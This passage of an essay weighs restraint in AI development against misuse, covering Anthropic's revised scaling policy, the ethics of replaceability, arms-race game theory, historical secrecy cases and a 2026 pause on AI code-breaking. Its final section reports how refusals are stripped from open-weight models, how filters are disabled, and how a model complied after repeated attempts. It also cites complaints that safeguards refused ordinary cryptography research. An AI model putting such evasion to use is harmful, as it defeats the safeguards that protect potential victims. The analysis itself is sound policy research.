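Other people accept that a capability is coming and conclude that a careful developer should reach it first. A company at the frontier can study the most capable models before anyone else has them and decide who receives them. Anthropic could choose to offer Mythos Preview to defenders because it had built the model. If a less cautious company had built such a model first, it might have sold it to everyone at once. Governments reason similarly about rival countries.

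*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by CA23, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, also lends the case some support. CA23 is mostly critical of Anthropic, but grants that commercial success gives the company influence over policy and that the company has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. CA23 understands the strategy as racing to build the most capable AI that Anthropic thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research.

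This argument works only if developers are interchangeable in their ability to build a capability but differ greatly in how they handle it. If every laboratory behaved alike, it would make no difference which one led. The leader's advantage must also last long enough to be useful, and CA23 expects Anthropic's to be less than a month. A company that races to stay ahead also gives its rivals a reason to hurry, which may leave everyone with less time.

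Anthropic's rules show how this reasoning works in practice. In September 2023 the company adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

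Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Futurism reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it was likely enough to prepare for.

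Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have less to do with rivals. Its tests could no longer show that the biological risk from its models was low, but did not show that it was high either, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had moved towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, for instance, considers protection against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

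Anthropic still promised to delay in two situations. It would hold back a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, for as long as it kept a significant lead. It would also delay if all its relevant competitors could show strong safety measures and it had not yet matched them. Both promises closely follow the logic of replaceability, because Anthropic would wait when waiting might make a difference. But they apply only to models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, so they cover few cases. Anthropic also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, and by the end of May it had issued three further versions of the policy.

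Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old promise contained an escape clause. In its later form, it allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it on balance, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and thought an honest statement of intent was better than a promise the company would break. The old rules had also given Anthropic an incentive to deny that a model was dangerous, since admitting it could have stopped the company's work.

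They still objected that a company's pause would be a credible warning of serious danger, whereas a risk report that justifies going ahead would attract less attention. They added that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. They also argued that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation than it was.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was angrier. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he credited the company with admitting the change in advance but said it had broken promises that people relied on. He noted that the old clause allowed Anthropic to relax only if a rival had already reached the danger or was about to, whereas Anthropic was now willing to get there first. He also quoted Oliver Habryka, a critic who said the company's employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound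 it. Habryka agreed that the old policy was unworkable but thought that people who break promises should be held accountable.

The criticism grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, and Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating rivals than about safety. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories called Anthropic unsafe and accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Quietly" is unfair, since Anthropic had published the new policy with a long explanation. But *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, about "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". That criticism is harder to answer, because any developer can believe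 that it is the careful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, observed that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be inadequate.

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This falls short of the 2023 policy, which also covered pausing training. Even so, it challenges the view that competition makes every pause pointless. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost to itself. It is too early to know whether this pause will meet those conditions.

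### Whether it matters who does it

Philosophers debated replaceability long before anyone applied it to AI. The best-known case is in Bernard Williams's contribution to *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find a job. His health is poor, he has small children, and his wife's work strains the family. An older colleague offers to get him a post at a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. When George says he opposes such research, the colleague replies that the laboratory will continue without him, and that the post will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the work with more zeal.

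If only outcomes matter, George should accept, because his family gains and the weapons arrive more slowly. Williams doubted that this could be the right answer. He held that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", and that a person has convictions around which he has built his life. Asking George to drop his convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful treats him as a channel for good results. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

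George would reduce the harm by working less zealously than his replacement, but a company that wants to lead must work faster than its competitors. His case therefore supports a careful developer joining the race only if the developer's care reduces the harm by more than its added speed increases it.

Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic to counting consequences, distinguished the claim that someone else will do a thing from the claim that one person's share is too small to matter in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). Against the second claim, he imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl, each has plainly done harm. Instead, each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, and every bandit says he has hurt nobody,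 but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. Developers who defend each release on the grounds that it adds little risk are in much the same position.

Glover was more willing to accept that someone else would act. He thought that where the outcome really would be the same, consequences give a person no direct reason to refuse. But he stressed that refusing may have the side effect of encouraging others to refuse, and that taking part may change the person who does it. He also suspected that people who refuse only to keep themselves blameless are being self-indulgent. Williams replied in 1976 that George need not be thinking about his own virtue and may simply be thinking about the weapons.

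Another answer rests on complicity rather than on George's character. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argued that each of the airmen who burned Dresden in 1945 was accountable for what they did together, even though the raid was so large that the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. His reason was that each intentionally took part. Criminal courts similarly hold a getaway driver responsible even if he proves that the gang had another driver ready.

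This reply is strongest where the developer shares the user's purpose, as it may when a company accepts a military contract. A company that publishes a general-purpose model does not share a fraudster's plan, so its fault, if any, is closer to carelessness. Even then, the fact that someone else would have released a similar model mainly affects how much good refusing would do, and a company that goes ahead is still responsible for the model it released.

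### When every developer reasons this way

In the earlier example, ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model. Each can truthfully say that at least one of the others will probably release it. If each therefore decides that its own restraint is pointless, all ten release the model and make their prediction come true. If none of them had reasoned this way, there would have been a 35% chance that nobody released it.

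Developers do influence one another in this way. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy of its kind, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that followed. If developers imitate restraint, they may also imitate its abandonment. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's February decision endorsed the logic of a race and so made others less willing to make sacrifices for safety.

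The objection fails if even one capable rival would go ahead whatever the others did, because the prediction would then be true even if nobody acted on the argument. If the rivals would all prefer to wait but fear being left behind, they need assurance that the others will wait too, and a leader that abandons restraint makes that harder. If one of them sees another's pause as a chance to overtake, assurance will not help and someone has to compel it to wait. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

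A developer could promise to hold back if its competitors do, rather than race them or hold back alone. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures is a step in that direction. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, including foreign ones that may not want inspectors. Conditional promises also don't settle who moves first. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other has, both can keep racing without breaking their word, unless they agree on a date and someone can check that both have slowed down.

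## The case for stopping research by agreement, and the historical record

Governments could sign a treaty under which everyone stops on the same date and inspectors check compliance, so that nobody has to slow down first. Supporters argue that nothing forces developers to keep building more capable models. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, calls inevitability "a choice, not a physical law". Most supporters mainly fear AI escaping human control rather than misuse, but a halt would also keep new abilities from criminals and armies. Whichever danger it is meant to prevent, a halt faces the same objection, that somebody else will go ahead.

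Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. The American drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost all countries have held back from human cloning and the genetic modification of babies, without an explicit agreement. Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

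These cases show that not every useful technology arrives as soon as it can. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a country that modified its citizens' genes would wait a generation for any advantage over its rivals, whereas a spy agency can use a model that finds software flaws the same week it gets one. The vaccine ban also shows that caution can cause deaths.

### When racing makes sense

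People who say that a halt is impossible usually have an arms race in mind. Grace tests this idea with a simple game where two players each decide whether to build a weapon. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. She then changes the rules so that building may destroy everything, in which case both players lose 10 units. The table gives the result for one player.

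| What happens | Ordinary arms race | Building always ends in disaster | 50% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In an ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, no matter what the other does. If building is certain to cause disaster, each does better by not building. If the chance of disaster is 50%, each does better by copying the other, so both would stop if they could trust each other to stop.

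More generally, if the chance of disaster is *p*, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p* and building alongside the other player is worth −1 − 10*p*. With these payoffs, racing always makes sense when *p* is below 45% and never when it is above 90%. In between, each player needs assurance that the other won't build. Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds aren't meaningful. But once the players believe the danger is large enough, a race can turn into a problem of trust, which inspectors can help with.

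Misuse mostly resembles the ordinary arms race, because a company whose model helps fraudsters does not bear the victims' losses, and a government may welcome a model that helps its spies. Governments should find it easier to agree about biological weapons, which Amodei thinks China has as much reason to fear as anyone.

In a comment on Sharpe's essay, Matthew Barnett denied that AI companies face a coordination problem. He wrote that an AI that killed everyone would kill its makers too, and that the benefits of AI are also widely shared, so each company already has good reason to weigh both. If companies still appear to race, he argued, they must disagree about how large the risk is. Barnett contrasted this with a factory that dumps its waste on other people. Even if his argument holds for extinction, most misuse is much more like the factory's pollution, because the harm falls mainly on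 people other than the developer.

### Banning the publication of algorithms

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who called for an international halt in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want governments to restrict research as well as computers. In *Why a research ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they note that a single 2017 paper described an algorithm that made it practical to train useful language models on specialised chips. They argue that another breakthrough might let people train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware. Governments would then have to police everyone's computers, and would fail sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that publishing clever new AI algorithms should be illegal.

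They accept that no law can stop scientists from thinking, and that some might form underground networks to share results. But they expect a ban to deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations", and would leave the rest to police and intelligence agencies. The figure is a guess, but most researchers would plausibly obey, since they need salaries, colleagues and large computers. A small group backed by a government would have all of these and no reason to fear the police.

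Enforcement would rely on controlling hardware. In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a developer currently needs an extraordinary number of specialised chips and a huge amount of electricity to create a leading model. Governments could control these without intruding on ordinary people any more than nuclear controls do. The treaty would bind governments too, so a state laboratory could not simply take over from the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that in ten years a laptop might be enough for meaningful AI development if chips and algorithms keep improving, which is why they want a halt now.

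Their plan leaves a large part of the misuse problem unsolved. A halt would stop new models, but attackers would still have every open-weight model that developers have already published, and could go on finding better ways to use them.

### Cheating and rivalry

Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, but they would have more trouble learning what it was being used for, because the same chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next. Gomes recommends chips that record large training runs. These would help, but a secret programme could use older or smuggled chips. Supporters of a treaty can reply that anyone who cheated would have fewer chips and no published research to work with, and so would progress more slowly, which is most of what supporters want.

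The falling need for computing power is harder to deal with. If developers need less of it each year to reach a given ability, inspectors have to look for ever smaller computers. A ban on publishing algorithms is meant to slow this decline, but inspectors can't track ideas by counting them, as they can with chips.

The most serious objection concerns rival states. Carl Shulman, also replying to Sharpe, supported an agreement between governments but opposed a pause by the United States alone. He thought a pause by the leader would let rivals close the gap, leaving everyone less time for safety work when it mattered most. He compared it to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs. Another commenter, Larks, suggested three ways he might be wrong: the other country might gain a large enough lead to be careful, it might be under less pressure and pause too, or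 it might slow down because it had been copying the leader. Shulman agreed that the last point had some truth but still expected the gap to close.

Larks probably has a point about copying, but it supports a short pause more than a long one, because a follower that has caught up has to do its own research. Grace adds that rivalry gives the follower some power. If only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

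Politicians would also have to maintain a treaty for years after the first alarm. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that accidents will give them enough reason to do so. Companies can dismiss a small accident as a fixable technical fault, and a very large one may come too late. Sterri and Skjelbred propose using workers' anger about lost jobs instead, and even suggest that campaigners might let automation run quickly to provoke it. They admit that this is ethically dubious and might also worsen misuse by leaving more skilled people unemployed and willing to do harm.

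### How China weighs openness against control

Much of this depends on China, whose companies publish the most capable open-weight models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and openness. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some listeners were wrong to conclude from the speech that China had chosen to publish its models whatever the risk. Xi also called for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable, and he ended with a warning about loss of control. Chinese regulations on generative AI likewise emphasize development and security equally. Webster thinks officials have not yet decided how to balance the two.

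China gains a good deal from publishing its AI models. The models reach programmers around the world, some of whom may later buy Chinese cloud services. Publishing helps start-ups attract investors and staff. It also suits companies that are short of chips, because customers can run the models on their own computers. And cheap open models undercut American companies while the United States restricts China's access to chips.

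Webster is confident that the Chinese government could stop these releases. He infers that officials did not see unacceptable risks in models such as DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change their minds, because the state already watches the platforms anyone would need to reach a large audience. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change their minds.

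That trigger may be getting closer. Webster was writing in August, when British and American testers still rated the best Chinese models well behind in attacking computer systems. On 8 December, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, had matched Claude Mythos 5 on its newest simulated networks (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking*). A criminal could use such a model to attack a Chinese bank as easily as an American one. If Beijing does restrict open models, people who say that China will always supply what others withhold will lose their best example.

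### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

People who worry about AI often cite the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard as an example. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) says the institute had Katja Grace investigate whether he really had foreseen nuclear weapons and acted to reduce the danger. He had certainly tried to reduce it. He thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, patented it and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In her *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked the historian how this was meant to help, since a patent usually makes an idea more public. The secret had little practical use at the time because nobody knew how to produce the reaction.

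That changed when chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms. Szilard urged other physicists not to publish their measurements, for fear that Germany would use them to build a bomb. But as Physics World's *Leo Szilard the physicist who envisaged nuclear weapons* recounts, three teams made the discovery in 1939: Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, Enrico Fermi's and that of Szilard and Walter Zinn. The Columbia teams sent their papers to a journal to put the date of their discovery on record, but asked the editor to delay publication.

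Joliot-Curie's team had already reported in March that splitting uranium released neutrons. When the Americans proposed that everyone withhold such results, he refused, replying that the idea was reasonable but too late because American newspapers had already reported related work from a laboratory in Washington. On 22 April his team published an estimate of the number of neutrons released. Two days later the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant wrote to the German military about the possibility of a nuclear explosive. Szilard had held back his own results for about a month, roughly as long as a journal might have taken to print them.

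Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) asks whether physicists with a deadly secret should keep it or follow their tradition of open inquiry. By the summer of 1940, with Germany in control of much of Europe, American physicists had largely chosen secrecy. Journal editors sent sensitive papers to a committee, which could hold them until after the war while recording who had made each discovery first. Grace mentions this arrangement as a model for AI because it let scientists keep quiet without losing credit.

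Keeping one result from this period secret may have hindered the German nuclear project. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. Szilard thought carbon would do, and wrote a manuscript on uranium and carbon that the Nuclear Museum dates to February 1940. Fermi's measurements that spring showed that very pure graphite, a form of carbon, would work, and Szilard persuaded him to withhold them. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested less pure graphite and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943.

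Publishing the graphite research would have made Bothe's mistake easier to correct, but nobody can say whether Germany would then have built a bomb. Even without publication, at least one German physicist worked out that impurities had spoiled Bothe's result, and army officials seem to have thought that pure graphite would cost too much. Germany also spent far less on its project than the United States did.

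The secrecy also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

### Secret codes and public mathematics

Around 1970, James Ellis, who worked for the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realised that two people could write to each other in code without first sharing a secret key, which had always been thought necessary. The recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another for unlocking them. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

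By then the secret had long lost its value. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman rediscovered Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ had been six or seven years ahead on the idea and two to four years ahead on the methods, but it made little use of them. The academics' version later protected online shopping and banking, so secrecy mainly made the public wait longer and denied GCHQ's mathematicians credit for two decades.

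A secret about breaking codes lasted longer. By 1974 engineers at IBM had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a cipher by comparing how it scrambles slightly different messages. They strengthened a new American standard cipher against it and kept the method secret at the request of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it around 1990. For about 15 years the standard was safer than outsiders knew, but designers elsewhere, unaware of the attack, made ciphers that it could break.

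Mathematicians need no rare material or special building, so neither GCHQ nor IBM could have known whether someone abroad had made the same discovery. The longer delay may also be partly due to luck, or to how few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s.

### Pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting genes from cancer-causing viruses. They had no power to enforce the pause, but no laboratory is known to have broken it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules for researchers it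 funded in 1976, and relaxed them as the experiments proved safer than expected.

Many laboratories could have done the experiments, but the pause lasted only about seven months. The scientists knew one another, relied on the same few funders and had little commercial reason to hurry. They used the time to agree on how to make laboratories safer and to develop weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them.

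The pause did not restrain governments that wanted weapons. In the same period the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a secret programme disguised as civilian research, and used genetic engineering to make germs that resisted antibiotics. It did this as a member of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and had no inspectors. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is the best historical evidence for the objection that a treaty restrains only the parties that intend to comply.

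Withholding existing results proved harder than postponing experiments. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. Flu researchers also announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and eventually extended it to a year.

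The papers came out in full in May and June 2012. Officials had failed to find a workable way to give the details only to scientists who needed them, and the board had changed its advice after seeing revised versions. Two teams had succeeded at almost the same time, so a third could presumably have followed. The dispute delayed publication by about six months, but it also led to closer review of such experiments, and from 2014 to 2017 the American government stopped funding some of them.

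### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

Secrecy about physics did little to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from published sources, and by 1967 they had a credible design. Making enriched uranium or plutonium is much harder because it takes large plants and specialised equipment, which inspectors and spy satellites have a reasonable chance of finding. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries accepted inspections in return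 for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the nuclear-armed states to work towards disarmament. American protection also gave allies such as West Germany less reason to want their own weapons.

Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, and some of the countries he had in mind might never have built a bomb anyway. The treaty also did not stop everyone. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. But although the treaty failed in a handful of countries over half a century, it kept the number of nuclear-armed countries far below what well-informed people had feared.

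### Which of these conditions AI shares

Restraint lasted longest where few people could do the work, the work required something scarce, and others could see it being done. The table compares the historical cases with the two parts of AI development that a treaty would have to cover.

| Case | Few capable groups | Scarce materials | Visible facilities | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
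| Neutron results, 1939 | Yes, but in several countries | No | No | Weeks |
| Graphite results, 1940 | Yes | Partly | No | Through the war |
| Public-key cryptography | No | No | No | Two to seven years |
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | No | No | About seven months, as planned |
| H5N1 papers | Yes | Partly | Partly | About six months |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Decades, with exceptions |
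| Training a frontier model | Yes | Yes, advanced chips | Yes, large data centres | Not yet tried by treaty |
| Inventing a better algorithm | No | Partly | No | Not yet tried by treaty |

Training a frontier model, like making plutonium, requires physical resources that inspectors could monitor, which strengthens the case for a treaty. But few businesses have a legitimate use for highly enriched uranium, while thousands have one for AI chips, so inspectors can't treat a large stock of chips as suspicious. And because a finished model is so easy to copy, a treaty would have to prevent training from being completed and stop publication as well.

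Better algorithms resemble public-key cryptography, although testing them takes some computing power. Experience suggests that secrecy could delay their spread by months or years, and that nobody would know when the delay would end.

### The limits on encryption-breaking work

An attempt to restrict AI research began in 2026, when companies found that their models were becoming good at breaking codes. At first they published their findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

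Later discoveries did affect systems in use. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) cites *New York Times* reporting that Anthropic knew by October of a weakness in elliptic-curve cryptography, a public-key method that protects web browsing, messages and banking apps. OpenAI reportedly replicated the finding in November. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had found weaknesses separately, that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that newer standards designed to resist quantum computers did not share them (Anthropic, 2026). The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

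American officials had been talking to the companies since the summer. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the Trump administration had asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. A Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) gave more detail. Anthropic had been holding off since October, and Google had brought its research almost to a standstill in November. The NSA was considering three further rules:

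- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.
- The NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first.

The NSA responded on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology", as The Straits Times reported in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), and that it was protecting the companies from foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked them to pause. On the same day, Anthropic forbade all its customers to use Claude to develop new ways of breaking widely used cryptography. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to claim the power to decide who sees such work and when.

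Critics doubt that restricting research can work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the research Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". American officials had a similar problem in the 1990s when they tried to control the export of strong encryption. Their rules covered software but not printed books, so supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code, took the books to Europe and scanned them.

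In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, the cryptographer Paul Grubbs (2026) fears that the restrictions will hurt defenders more than attackers, because engineers need capable models to understand the new attacks and design replacements. Colleagues had told him that models were refusing ordinary academic work they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic expected its new safeguards to affect less than 0.006% of sessions on its Opus models, but acknowledged that they might block the design of new cryptography and some research in number theory. Those sessions could still make up a large share of cryptographers' use. Grubbs also thinks the NSA could get the control over academic cryptography that it has wanted for half a century.

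There is good reason to worry about the NSA's role, since it breaks codes as well as protecting them. If the agency saw every discovery first, it could use a weakness against other countries before anyone fixed it. Fewer people could then misuse the discovery, but misuse would still be possible.

The pause has one advantage over Szilard's campaign, because the few companies known to be doing the work are in one country and have mostly cooperated. It has little in common with nuclear controls. VandeHei reported that the companies thought they might break encryption if they used enough computing power, so the need for chips may be an obstacle for now. But inspectors could not easily distinguish this research from other mathematics. Every rival could also learn roughly where to look from the NSA's public warning and the later press reports that named elliptic curves, much as Flyorov did from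 the missing papers.

A pause could still help if it lasted long enough for people to replace the vulnerable encryption. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. For everyone else, American and British authorities have set a target of early 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Foreign governments are collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption will not protect what they have already copied.

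## Whether safeguards can stop misuse of hosted and downloaded models

Most developers continue their research, release their models, and rely on safeguards to keep criminals from using them. If safeguards were reliable, there would be much less disagreement, because a company could offer a capable model to the public and turn away only the people who meant harm. How reliable they are depends on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

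### What each layer does

As a first layer of protection, the developer removes dangerous material from the training data before training begins, so that the model never learns some of what an attacker would want to know. Later, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Both layers are part of the model's weights, so downloaded copies include them.

A hosted service adds the other layers around the model. Filters check one question or answer at a time, while monitoring tools search many conversations for patterns that no single message reveals, such as one account probing hundreds of companies for weaknesses. Identity checks link an account to a real person or organisation.

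| Layer | What it does | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Survives, though further training can put the knowledge back |
| Trained refusals | Make the model decline harmful requests | Survive until someone removes them |
| Input and output filters | Block dangerous questions and answers | The user can switch them off |
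| Monitoring | Spots suspicious patterns of use | Lost |
| Identity checks | Establish who the customer is | Lost |
| Account bans | Cut off known offenders | Lost |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running an open-weight model can easily disable the filters its developer publishes with it. The filters still help a school or a business that wants them. People have altered thousands of open-weight text models to remove their refusals. Few attackers need the skill to do this themselves, because an altered copy spreads as easily as the original. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

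Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept most of this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which is notable because Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, helped to write it. They think the one remaining obstacle is the amount of computing power and expertise needed to run and alter the largest open models, so they expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the danger. That is probably right for now, but it would change if someone with enough computers hosted an altered model and sold access to it.

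Developers can at least look for faults before they publish a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of its GLM-5.3 model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How often open models refuse

The best evidence concerns an earlier model, GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese ones. The American models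 had their hosted filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 had only its own refusals, but the comparison is fair because an attacker would face the same difference.

In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The two findings about GLM-5.2 seem to conflict, but the model may be reacting to how a request is worded. It usually declines when a user states a criminal purpose and helps with similar work when the user doesn't.

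Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had much the same experience when it tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the testing as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but usually complied after a few more attempts. None of these testers had removed the models' refusals first, so an attacker who did so would encounter even fewer.

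Terrorism gets less attention in such tests than hacking or biology. In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists using the internet, ran a pilot study that put harmful requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Almost a third gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and in another 15% of cases they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it.

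The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives, but helped with roughly two-thirds of more routine requests about planning and avoiding detection. Developers had apparently concentrated on the questions they expected terrorists to ask.

The study probably understates what a persistent user could obtain, since the testers asked each question once and never followed up. But the sample included two models whose refusals somebody had already removed, and these raised the average slightly by complying with 89% and 100% of requests. Openness did not determine how the other models ranked. The safest were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. A developer can therefore train an open model to refuse well, but cannot stop others from removing the refusals.

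### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Refusals are easy to remove because the harmful knowledge remains in the model. Filtering the training data addresses this by leaving that knowledge out. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes careful selection of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

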